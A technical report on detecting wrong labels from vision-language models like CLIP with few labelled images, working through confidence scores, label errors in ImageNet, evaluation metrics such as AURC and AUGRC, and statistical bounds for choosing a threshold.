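# Detecting wrong labels from vision-language models with few labelled images

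## What counts as a misclassification, and what a detector does about it

Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction or error detection, is the task of deciding whether each label from a classifier is likely to be wrong. The classifiers here are vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Given a photograph and a list of class names, the model returns the name that fits best. It returns a name for every photograph and often gives a wrong name a high probability. A detector is an extra step that flags doubtful labels before anyone acts on them. In the few-shot version of the task, the detector's builder has only a few labelled images per class, typically 1 to 16.

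### How a contrastive model labels an image

CLIP is a contrastive model, which means it scores how well an image matches a text. It does not generate text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector called an embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Training adjusted the encoders to produce similar embeddings for an image and its own text, and dissimilar embeddings for mismatched images and texts.

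To label a new image, the user first writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a Siberian husky". This text is the class prompt. The text encoder turns the prompt of class $c$ into an embedding $t_c$, and the image encoder turns the image $x$ into an embedding $f$. The cosine similarity between the two depends only on the angle between them:

$$s_c = \frac{f \cdot t_c}{\|f\|\,\|t_c\|}$$

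A softmax then converts the similarities for all $C$ classes into probabilities that sum to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}\exp(s_k/\tau)}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_c\, p_c$$

$\tau$ is the temperature. CLIP's developers started it at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ cannot fall below 0.01. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this minimum value in its experiments.

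Suppose the image shows an American Eskimo dog, a white breed with pointed ears like a husky's, and the list has three classes. The following calculation uses invented but plausible cosines.

| Class | Cosine | Cosine / 0.01 | Exponential, relative to the largest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 0.29 | 29 | 1.000 | 87.6% |
| American Eskimo dog | 0.27 | 27 | 0.135 | 11.8% |
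| Samoyed | 0.24 | 24 | 0.007 | 0.6% |

The model labels the dog a husky with 88% probability, although the husky cosine is only 0.02 larger than the next highest. At a temperature of 1, husky would still win, but each class would get a probability of roughly one third. The numbers are made up, but the mistake is real, and *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same high-confidence confusion as its motivating case.

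The ratio of two class probabilities is $\exp((s_a - s_b)/\tau)$, so at $\tau = 0.01$ each 0.01 increase in the difference between the two cosines multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Only differences between cosines matter, so adding 0.1 to all three rows of the table, or subtracting it, leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### A score and a threshold

A detector has two parts. A confidence score $\kappa(x)$ attaches a number to the prediction for image $x$, and a threshold $\delta$ divides the predictions into two groups:

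$$g(x) = \begin{cases}\text{accept} & \text{if } \kappa(x) \ge \delta\\ \text{flag as probably wrong} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Apart from differences in notation, this rule appears in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which studies ordinary image classifiers. It also appears in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and in the paper by Dong and colleagues. The methods differ in their choice of $\kappa$. The simplest choice is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class. For the dog above, the MSP is 0.88, so a threshold of 0.80 would miss the wrong label. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would catch it, but would also flag every correct label that scores below 0.90.

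A good score is therefore lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. If every wrong prediction scored lower than every right one, some threshold would separate the two groups perfectly, whatever the actual scores were.

The response to a flagged label depends on the application. Dong and colleagues envision a person reviewing the flagged cases. Zhu and colleagues give the examples of a diagnosis network that hands an uncertain case to a doctor, and of a car that relies more on its other sensors, or sounds an alarm, when its camera network is unsure about an obstacle. An operator can also pass the image to a second, slower model, or return no answer, which some papers call selective classification. The detector does not supply the right label in any of these cases, and a low score for "husky" is not evidence that the second-ranked label is correct. Correcting the label is a separate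 problem. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) first predict the failure and then, in an exploratory step, mask parts of the image or alter the model's internal features to see whether the label becomes correct.

### An object outside the class list

Suppose we give the same three-class dog classifier an image of a bicycle, and the cosines are 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, all far below those of the dog. The softmax still gives "Siberian husky" about 95%, more than the dog got, because it depends only on the gaps between the cosines. The bicycle image is out-of-distribution, meaning that it belongs to none of the candidate classes, so no label could be right. Misclassification detection assumes that the correct label is one of the candidates.

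In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated detecting misclassified examples and detecting out-of-distribution examples as separate problems, although they used the same score for both. They also showed that the raw probability is unreliable for inputs that belong to none of the classes. A network trained to read handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

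Although the two problems are similar, a technique for out-of-distribution detection can make wrong predictions on listed classes harder to detect. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) provides the best test of this, using a well-known technique called outlier exposure. The technique adds images from unlisted classes to the training set and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the listed classes for those images. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, outlier exposure lowered the AUROC for finding errors from 88.5% to 86.4%. (AUROC is the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one.) FPR95, the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct ones, rose from 56.6% to 63.0%. On the easier ten-class CIFAR-10, the AUROC hardly changed, from 93.14% to 93.09%,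 but FPR95 rose from 30.2% to 38.8%. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure also lowers the confidence of correct predictions on listed classes, which brings them nearer to the errors.

Zhu and colleagues add that errors on known classes are harder to spot than outside images, because networks are more confident about them. Hendrycks and Gimpel's older figures only partly support this. Their score reached an AUROC of 93% for errors and 96% for outside images on CIFAR-10, and 87% and 90% on CIFAR-100. On handwritten digits the order reversed, with 97% for errors and 91% for outside images. So the claim seems to hold for natural photographs, and it depends on the choice of outside images.

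Ma and colleagues sort errors into in-distribution, out-of-distribution and adversarial ones (the last caused by deliberate tampering with the image), but their "out-of-distribution" images are blurred, speckled, spattered or oversaturated pictures of listed classes. The correct label for a blurred husky is still on the list, so a wrong label for it is a misclassification by the definition above. They also point out that an unusual input need not produce a wrong label.

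### Why calibrated probabilities can miss the husky

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match its observed accuracy. Formally, with $\hat{p}$ for the probability of the predicted class and $y$ for the true class,

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p^*) = p^* \quad \text{for every } p^* \in [0,1].$$

If a hundred images all score 0.88 and 88 of their labels are right, the score is perfectly calibrated on those images. The American Eskimo dog may well be one of the other 12, but no threshold on this score can separate it from the 88 correct ones. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example: on a dataset with two equally common classes, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its score gives no information about which labels are wrong. A badly calibrated score can still identify errors. If a model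 gives 0.62 to all its correct labels and 0.61 to all its wrong ones, a threshold of 0.615 finds every error.

Arithmetic alone shows that calibration can improve without improving error detection. To see whether this happens in practice, Zhu and colleagues applied popular calibration methods and then measured error detection. For a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, plain training gave an AUROC of 90.8%. Label smoothing, which trains towards slightly less than full certainty, lowered it to 81.9%, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered it to 86.9%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right, left it almost unchanged at 90.7%. Mixup did improve FPR95, from 45.0% to 41.2%, but these results don't support the common assumption that fixing the probabilities will also find the errors. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024),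 found that none of the popular calibration and out-of-distribution methods it examined reliably beat the simple baseline.

These networks all learned from scratch on one dataset, and CLIP, a contrastive model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, might behave differently. But Dong and colleagues see the same pattern in CLIP, at least for scores borrowed from out-of-distribution detection, which are more elaborate than plain MSP but often do worse.

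### Accuracy, and labels that are themselves wrong

A detector flags predictions that are likely to be wrong but doesn't change them, so it doesn't raise the model's accuracy. Suppose a model labels 700 of 1,000 images correctly, and a detector flags 200 predictions, of which 150 are wrong. Accuracy is still 70%, but the error rate among the 800 accepted predictions is just under 19%, down from 30% for the full set. The distinction is blurry in the literature because the same labelled images can be used both to detect errors and to improve accuracy. Dong and colleagues report that their stored reference images also raise zero-shot accuracy (accuracy from class names alone) by 5.65% on average. A method that changes the labels also changes which errors remain for the detector to find, so detectors used with different classifiers are solving slightly different problems.

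Accuracy and error detection both count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the label in the dataset, even though that label may be mistaken. ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, is the best-studied case. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake from another continent, which the annotators identified by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A model that answers "sidewinder" with high confidence is right, but the benchmark counts its answer as a confident error. A detector that gives this correct answer a low score is even credited with catching a mistake.

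Images with several listed objects cause a milder form of the problem. Volkov and colleagues put 33.3% of the validation images in this group. One is officially labelled "computer mouse" but also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, which are all ImageNet classes, so "computer keyboard" is a fair answer that counts as wrong. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) argued that the single label in such cases reflects how the dataset was built more than what the picture shows. A further 3.8% of the images contain no object from the class list, which makes them out-of-distribution images in a test set that is supposed to have none.

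Some class names also overlap. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) includes examples of an image labelled "screen" that could equally be "monitor", and one labelled "mushroom" where "agaric" is the more specific class. If two prompts match an image equally well, a contrastive model can't give either a probability above 50%, so MSP will be low even when the model has recognised the object.

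*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses the new annotations to measure how much of a benchmark's counted error comes from problems with the labels. With separate rules for duplicate classes and unsure cases, it puts the overall share of wrong labels at 11.1%. The share rises to 28% among images counted as errors for a single ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, and to 61% among those counted as errors for all 66 supervised classifiers in the study. A further 26% of this last group have a correct label but show several listed objects. Newer networks are affected too. Of the images that a large CLIP model misclassifies under every one of 324 different crops, 53.6% have a wrong label.

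The share of wrong labels differs from the share of "errors" that were really correct answers, because a model can also be wrong about a mislabelled image, and it can name a second object that the annotators listed in an image whose label is correct. Guo also found that for 71% of the images that all 66 classifiers get "wrong", at least one classifier names a class that the new annotators found in the picture. All these figures depend on the annotators, and an earlier relabelling effort agrees with the new one about whether the label is right for only 86% of the images. Even so, these labelling problems affect the failures that a detector is meant to find, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between detectors on ImageNet. This report still follows every paper in defining a misclassification as a prediction that differs from the dataset's label.

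### What few-shot means

In an $N$-shot setting, the developer has $N$ labelled images of each class. Zeng and colleagues set $N$ to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The total can still be large when there are many classes. With 16 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the developer has 16,000 labelled images, though this is only 1.25% of the benchmark's 1.28 million training images. The developer can use the labelled images in four ways.

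- They can teach the model better class prompts. Zeng and colleagues place 16 trainable vectors in front of each class name and adjust them until the labelled images get the right labels, with an additional penalty meant to curb overconfidence.
- They can serve as stored references. Dong and colleagues average the embeddings of a class's images into one vector, a visual prototype, and check whether a new image resembles the prototype of its predicted class. The basic version needs no training.
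- They can train an error predictor, a small separate network. Lafon and colleagues feed theirs the embeddings of the image and of the class names, and train it to output 1 when the model's label is wrong and 0 when it is right.
- They can set the threshold $\delta$.

The developer may not use test images for any of these jobs. The jobs must also share a small set of labelled images, only 160 if there are ten classes with 16 images each. If the developer fits the class prompts to all 160, their scores will be higher than those of new images, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions on them will reject more than 5% of the correct predictions on new images. An error predictor also needs examples of errors, and a model that is right 90% of the time makes only about 16 errors on those 160 images.

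At least one recent detector for CLIP exceeds this budget. Ma and colleagues draw two samples, each 5% of a collection they built from the full ImageNet and CIFAR training sets plus distorted copies. Five percent of ImageNet alone is 64 images per class.

Working with so few labelled images matters because labels tend to be scarcest where errors do the most harm. Labelling a medical image takes a clinician's time. Expert labels are also hard to get in less serious cases, such as the snake. The seven annotators in the ImageNet project were trained for the job but were not zoologists, and Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert label beat the average of ten from crowd workers on fine-grained categories. Some classes are rare, as Zeng and colleagues note, so there may be only a few images to label. Class lists also change. Adding a class to a contrastive model takes one more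 line of text, while a conventional network needs retraining. If a detector required thousands of labelled images of each new class, that advantage would be lost.

### From softmax baselines to pre-trained models

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer predates deep learning; Zhu and colleagues trace it to Chow's optimal rejection rule for Bayes classifiers. For neural networks, the usual starting point is Hendrycks and Gimpel's MSP baseline, which later papers generally date to its 2017 conference version. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 had an average MSP of 80%, so the probability itself was misleading. But correct predictions mostly scored higher still, so ranking by MSP was useful for separating them from wrong ones, with the AUROC of 93% mentioned above.

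For several years researchers tried to improve on this by changing how the classifier learns. Some trained a second network to recognise the first one's errors, and ran into the problem that a modern network makes hardly any errors on its own training images. (A zero-shot CLIP has never been fitted to the task's images, so it escapes this objection until somebody tunes it on them.) Moon and colleagues found a way around the shortage with their correctness ranking loss, or CRL. It records the fraction $c_i$ of times that the network got training image $i$ right as training went on, and treats that as a stand-in for how easy the image is. For a pair with $c_i > c_j$ it adds the penalty

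$$\max\bigl(0,\ (c_i - c_j) - (\kappa_i - \kappa_j)\bigr),$$

which is zero only if the easier image's confidence is higher by at least the difference in its record. On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network this cut the average error rate over all possible thresholds, times 1,000, from 9.11 to 6.02. With another architecture, VGG-16, the gain was small, from 7.10 to 6.78.

In 2023 Zhu and colleagues knew of only two methods that beat the MSP baseline, CRL and one of their own. They added FMFP, which steers training towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the network's weights do little harm. They reasoned that correct predictions survive such changes better than lucky or wrong ones. OpenMix, from the same group, made the idea of using outside images work. It puts them in a separate "reject" class and blends them with ordinary training images so that they lie closer to the real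 errors.

CRL, FMFP and OpenMix all change how a model is trained, so they can't be applied to a finished model. Zeng and colleagues say that this, and the amount of computation required, has confined the field to small datasets such as CIFAR. Most of the work does use such datasets, but the calibration study by Zhu and colleagues also included ImageNet, with a small residual network.

Pre-trained vision-language models removed the need to start from scratch, and several groups adopted them within months of one another in 2025. Zeng and colleagues describe their work as the first to study efficient tuning of such a model for this task. Their claim covers only efficient tuning, and in the same year Nguyen, Li and Peng published a detector for CLIP that needs no tuning and relies on lists of human-level concepts for each class. Dong and colleagues then tested stored prototypes on 17 datasets,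 and Lafon and colleagues tested a trained error predictor on 16, including web-scale collections of captioned images.

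## Measuring a detector and setting its threshold

Researchers test a detector by checking how well its confidence scores separate right predictions from wrong ones on unseen labelled images. Zeng and colleagues report six measures of this separation, plus accuracy. The six can rank the same two methods differently, partly because some of them improve with the classifier's accuracy as well as the detector's quality.

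### Ten predictions, scored by hand

The table lists ten invented predictions in order of confidence. The fourth is the American Eskimo dog that the model called a husky. For each row, coverage is the share of predictions accepted if the threshold is set just below that row's confidence, and risk is the error rate among those accepted.

| Place | Score | Prediction | Coverage | Errors accepted | Risk |
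|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.83 | right | 50% | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.76 | right | 60% | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.71 | right | 70% | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.52 | right | 90% | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.35 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 0.300 |

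AUROC compares every right prediction with every wrong one and measures how often the right one scores higher. Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs. The husky scores below three right predictions, the error at 0.60 below six, and the error at 0.35 below all seven. The right prediction therefore scores higher in 3 + 6 + 7 = 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 76.2%. A tied pair counts as half.

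FPR95 needs a threshold that accepts at least 95% of the right predictions. Six out of seven is only 86%, so the threshold must drop to 0.52 to accept all seven. It then also accepts two of the three errors, so FPR95 is 66.7%. FPR95 is measured at a single threshold and is noisy on a small test set. If a model makes 100 errors and the detector accepts about 60 of them, the standard error is around 5 percentage points. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a model with 71% accuracy makes over 14,000 errors, and the standard error falls to about 0.4 points.

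The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. A good detector keeps risk low as coverage increases. At full coverage, risk equals the model's overall error rate, here 0.3, whichever detector is used.

AURC is the area under this curve. The simplest estimate, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses, is the mean of the ten risks:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{0 + 0 + 0 + 0.250 + 0.200 + 0.167 + 0.143 + 0.250 + 0.222 + 0.300}{10} = 0.1532$$

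Papers usually multiply this by 1,000 and print 153.2. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) calculates the area slightly differently, joining the points with straight lines and dividing by the width of the range, which would give 153.5 here. The gap between the two conventions shrinks as the test set grows. Pooling predictions can make a larger difference. The Pap smear study tested five parts of its data separately, with a different temperature for each, and warns that the AURC of all the predictions together can differ appreciably from the average of the five.

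E-AURC is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same predictions. With all seven right predictions ranked first, the risk is zero up to 70% coverage and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. The mean over the ten coverage levels is 0.0647, or 64.7 when multiplied by 1,000, so E-AURC is 153.2 − 64.7 = 88.5.

The two remaining measures are areas under precision-recall curves. AUPR-Success treats right predictions as the target. At each right prediction, counting from the top of the list, it takes the share of predictions so far that are right, then averages these shares. They are 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7 and 7/9, which average 89.5%. AUPR-Error treats errors as the target and counts from the bottom. The errors are at positions one, three and seven from the bottom, so the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/7, which average 69.8%.

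AUPR-Success adds little to the risk-coverage curve, because the precision among accepted predictions is one minus the risk. AUPR-Error is more informative for someone reviewing the flagged images, because it reflects how many of them are real errors. If errors are rare, a reviewer can spend most of their time checking correct labels even when the detector has a good AUROC.

### Which measures also reward accuracy

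A detector that assigns random scores makes the mixing easy to see. Suppose we pair it first with a model that is right 70% of the time, then with one that is right 90% of the time. On a large test set, the measures would be as follows.

| Measure | Random score, 70% accuracy | Random score, 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 50% | 50% |
| FPR95 | 95% | 95% |
| AUPR-Success | 70% | 90% |
| AUPR-Error | 30% | 10% |
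| AURC (×1,000) | 300 | 100 |
| E-AURC (×1,000) | 250 | 95 |

When the model improves but the detector remains worthless, only AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. AURC and AUPR-Success improve because the model is more accurate, while AUPR-Error gets worse. Published results show the same effect. Zeng and colleagues tested CoOp, a method that learns class prompts from a few images, with two versions of CLIP. With the less accurate image encoder (63.38% accuracy against 71.44%), AUROC was slightly lower, 81.77% against 82.83%, but AUPR-Error was much higher, 70.81% against 63.45%, because the weaker encoder makes more errors.

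The E-AURC row is the surprising one, because subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking removes only part of the effect of accuracy.

AUROC measures how well a detector separates wrong labels from correct ones, but not how many labels are wrong. Suppose one model has 90% accuracy and a detector AUROC of 85%, while another has 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 90%. The second model's errors are easier to separate, but it makes three times as many, and averaged over all coverages, more of them get through. For this reason, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object to judging detectors by AUROC alone. Many methods change the classifier as well as the score, and a method should get no credit for adding errors that are easy to catch. They recommended AURC because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score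 separates its errors.

### What a perfect ranking would score

The AURC of a perfect ranking depends only on the overall error rate $r$. On a large test set, the risk stays at zero until the detector has accepted all the right predictions, at coverage $1-r$. At any higher coverage $c$, the accepted errors make up $c-(1-r)$ of the test set, so the risk is $1-(1-r)/c$. Integrating from $1-r$ to 1 gives

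$$\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

For the ten predictions, the approximation gives 50.3 instead of the exact 64.7 because the sample is so small. On 50,000 images, the two values are the same after rounding.

E-AURC is AURC minus this quantity, so readers can check any published row that also gives the accuracy. For CoOp with 16 labelled images per class on ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues report an AURC of 104.04, an E-AURC of 58.71 and an accuracy of 71.44%. The AURC and E-AURC differ by 45.33, and the formula gives 45.34 for $r = 0.2856$, so the row is consistent.

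Another row in the same paper is inconsistent. For their own method with a ResNet-50 image encoder, Zeng and colleagues report 152.17, 76.49 and 65.71%. The first two differ by 75.68, but an accuracy of 65.71% implies a difference of 66.97, and rounding can't explain a gap of almost nine. An accuracy of 63.71% would give exactly 75.68, so the most likely explanation is one mistyped digit. Correcting it would cut the method's accuracy lead over CoOp with that encoder from 2.3 points to 0.3.

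The formula also splits an improvement in AURC into two parts. When CoOp goes from 4 to 16 images per class, its AURC falls by 11.89, from 115.93 to 104.04. A lower E-AURC accounts for 5.90 of that. The other 5.99 comes from accuracy rising from 69.72% to 71.44%, which lowers the AURC that even a perfect detector would get.

### Why a few confident errors can decide AURC

An error counts in the risk at every coverage that includes it, so errors near the top of the list weigh more. In the ten-prediction example, the husky in fourth place contributes 110 of the 153 points, the error in eighth place 34 and the last one 10. If the husky moved up to first place, it would contribute 293 points. In a large test set, the weight of an error is $-\ln u$, where $u$ is the fraction of predictions ranked above it. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes AURC in this weighted form. Among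 50,000 images, an error in first place weighs about 16 times as much as one in the middle.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives far too much weight to errors among the most confident predictions. Three of them had also worked on the paper that recommended AURC. Two detectors with the same accuracy and AUROC can have quite different AURCs. For example, if seven predictions are right and three are wrong, ranked from most to least confident, errors in places 4, 8 and 10 give an AUROC of 76.2% and an AURC of 153.2. Errors in places 3, 9 and 10 give the same AUROC but an AURC of 174.0, and errors in places 6, 7 and 9 give the same AUROC but an AURC of 133.6. Traub and colleagues also built an example with 20 predictions in which AURC rates a detector as better although both its accuracy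 and its AUROC are lower.

They found the same reversal in a real comparison on CIFAR-10. One method had better accuracy and a better ranking than its rival, but a worse AURC. It made 446 errors on the test images, and a few near the top of the confidence ranking were responsible for most of the harm to its AURC. The images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. As with the sidewinder in ImageNet, a confident right answer to a mislabelled image counts as an error, and AURC gives such errors the most weight.

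Their replacement, AUGRC, changes the denominator. It divides the accepted errors by the size of the whole test set instead of by the number of accepted predictions, and then averages over all coverages as before. The weight of an error becomes $1-u$, so an error in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle. For right-or-wrong errors there is a simple formula, with $a$ for accuracy:

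$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The ten predictions have an AUGRC of 0.2381 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.045 = 0.095, or 95 on the scale of 1,000, and so do the two other arrangements with the same AUROC. A perfect ranking would score 0.045, and ranking mistakes add the other 0.05. Traub and colleagues explain AUGRC as the probability that, of two randomly drawn predictions, either both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher score. Their formula gives half that probability, so AUGRC cannot exceed 0.5.

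Most papers report AUROC and accuracy, so readers can compute AUGRC themselves. This helps when other measures conflict. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes, Zeng and colleagues' method has a better AUROC than CoOp (89.73% to 89.40%) but a slightly worse E-AURC (12.35 to 12.31). The formula gives an AUGRC of 14.5 for their method and 15.3 for CoOp. The E-AURC gap of 0.04 is tiny, because on a test set of 5,000 images, a single error in the prediction ranked most confident adds about 1.8.

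Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets under both measures to see how often the choice of measure changes a conclusion. They used 500 random resamples of each test set to check that the rankings were stable. The top three scores changed with the measure on five of the six datasets.

AURC's emphasis on errors among the most confident predictions can be reasonable, for example when an operator will accept only the most confident tenth. For such cases, Traub and colleagues suggest computing AUGRC over only the relevant range. But AURC is a poor way to compare methods in general if its result depends on a few images, particularly when those images may have wrong labels.

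### What has changed since

Researchers have adopted AUGRC gradually. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports it next to AURC. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) discusses it but calls it the "Goals-Reweighted Curve", although "GRC" stands for generalized risk-coverage. Zeng and colleagues still use AURC and E-AURC. An earlier fix, by Cattelan and Silva, rescales E-AURC between the best and worst values it should take. This makes scores easier to compare across models, but Traub and colleagues point out that it does not change how confident errors are weighted.

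Jaeger and colleagues also found that the plain softmax baseline did best overall in their comparison, and that rounding can distort its ranking of predictions. This can happen with CLIP because its temperature is small. In 16-bit arithmetic, any probability above about 0.9998 rounds to exactly 1. If only one other label has a non-negligible probability, the top label reaches that level when its cosine similarity is about 0.083 higher. All such predictions then tie for the highest confidence. The area measures need a rule for ties, such as averaging over every possible order of the tied predictions. Computing the softmax at higher precision avoids most ties.

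A newer criticism is that AURC ignores how serious each error is. If two errors swap places in the ranking, AURC stays the same, even if one confuses two breeds of dog and the other labels a melanoma as harmless. *UtilityBench* (2026), a study of language models, proves that this holds for any measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers, and gives cases where AURC and a measure that accounts for severity rank two systems in opposite orders. E-AURC also ignores severity, as does AUGRC when every error counts as 1. AUGRC can weight errors differently, but someone has to supply the weights, and none of the usual image benchmarks includes them.

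Comparing detectors can also require many labels. Two confidence scores for the same classifier always tie on accuracy, so that comparison needs no labels, but every image can contribute to a difference in their AUGRCs. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) calculated how many labels a researcher must read before the remaining ones can no longer change the winner. In ten tests with pre-trained image classifiers, choosing between confidence scores required 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best AUGRC lowered this to 50% to 67%. This standard is strict because it requires certainty about one fixed set of images, and a statistical judgement could need fewer labels. Still, a developer with 160 labelled images has too few to pick the best of several close detectors by testing them.

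### Choosing a threshold

Even with a perfect AUROC, an operator has to decide which scores to treat as too low. FPR95 uses a threshold, but researchers set it from the test labels, which an operator doesn't have. Jaeger and colleagues note that work on failure detection tends to neglect how to choose a threshold.

A threshold that works for one model may not work for another. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) compute an uncertainty between 0 and 1 from the softmax probability and from how typical the image looks for its predicted class. They flag a prediction when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They tried a range of thresholds on five datasets and measured F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 peaked between 0.4 and 0.6 for CLIP, and between 0.1 and 0.4 for SigLIP, another contrastive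 model. They conclude that 0.4 works for both, though it is at the edge of both ranges. A developer who had chosen 0.5 for CLIP, as they do in their illustrations, would be outside the good range after switching to SigLIP.

A high F1 also doesn't show how many accepted labels will be wrong. An operator usually wants a guarantee such as "at most 5% of accepted labels are wrong". Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed selection with guaranteed risk (SGR) to provide one. The operator sets a target risk and an allowed chance of failure, and the algorithm uses labelled images to find a threshold that meets both. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses SGR to decide which molecular identifications from mass spectra to accept. It compares confidence scores by the coverage they reach at a given target risk, and checks on separate data that the error rate stays within the bound.

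The basic arithmetic is simple for a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the true risk among accepted predictions is $R$. The chance that $n$ accepted predictions on fresh images are all correct is $(1-R)^n$. If the operator does see $n$ correct predictions and no errors, the 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of $R$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$R_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 5.03% for $n = 58$ and 4.95% for $n = 59$, so an operator needs at least 59 accepted predictions with no errors to claim a risk below 5%. If there are errors, the operator needs more predictions, and the number can be calculated from the binomial distribution.

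| Bound on risk (95% confidence) | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

By comparison, the ten-class, 16-shot case has 160 labelled images. If the operator saves all of them for this test and the detector accepts 80%, at most two of the 128 accepted predictions can be wrong under a 5% bound on the risk. With one image per class there are ten images, and even if the detector accepts all ten predictions and none is wrong, the test shows only that the risk is below 26%.

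The counts in the table are also optimistic, because a good detector can fail the test by chance. If the true risk is 3%, which is below the target, the chance of seeing no errors among 59 accepted predictions is only 17%. Trying several thresholds on the same images and keeping the best one breaks the guarantee, because one of them may pass by luck. A simple correction is to divide the allowed 5% chance of failure among the thresholds. With eight candidates, each gets 0.625%, and the number of error-free predictions needed rises from 59 to 99.

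### Why the images that built a detector can't certify it

The calculation assumes that the test images are newly sampled from the same source as the images on which the detector will be used. Images used to build the detector do not qualify, even if the method involves no training in the usual sense.

A detector can score the images used to build it higher than new images of the same class. For example, some detectors compare an image with a visual prototype, the average embedding of a class's labelled images. Suppose that any two images of a class have a cosine similarity of 0.7. With one labelled image per class, the prototype is that image's embedding, so the image's similarity to the prototype is 1.00, while a new image of the class gets 0.70. With four images per class, the similarities are 0.88 for an image used in the prototype and 0.80 for a new one. With sixteen, they are 0.85 and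 0.83, so a threshold of 0.84 would accept the images used in the prototype and reject typical new ones of the same class. Trained prompts and error predictors have the same problem.

The labelled images therefore have to be divided between building the detector and testing it, which leaves fewer for each. If the developer with 160 images keeps eight per class for building the detector, 80 remain for the test. At 75% coverage, the detector accepts 60 predictions, just enough for the 5% bound if none of them is wrong.

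An $N$-shot sample contains the same number of images of every class, but real images rarely arrive in equal numbers. Ordinary benchmarks hide this problem. ImageNet's validation set, for example, is also balanced, with 50 images per class, so a threshold set on an $N$-shot sample carries over to it reasonably well. If most of a clinic's scans come from one class on which the model often errs, the true risk can be well above a bound calculated on a balanced sample. The operator would have to weight the classes by how common they are, or label a random sample of incoming images.

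### A set of labels instead of a flag

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, for example 90%, instead of accepting or flagging one label. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) applies it to CLIP.

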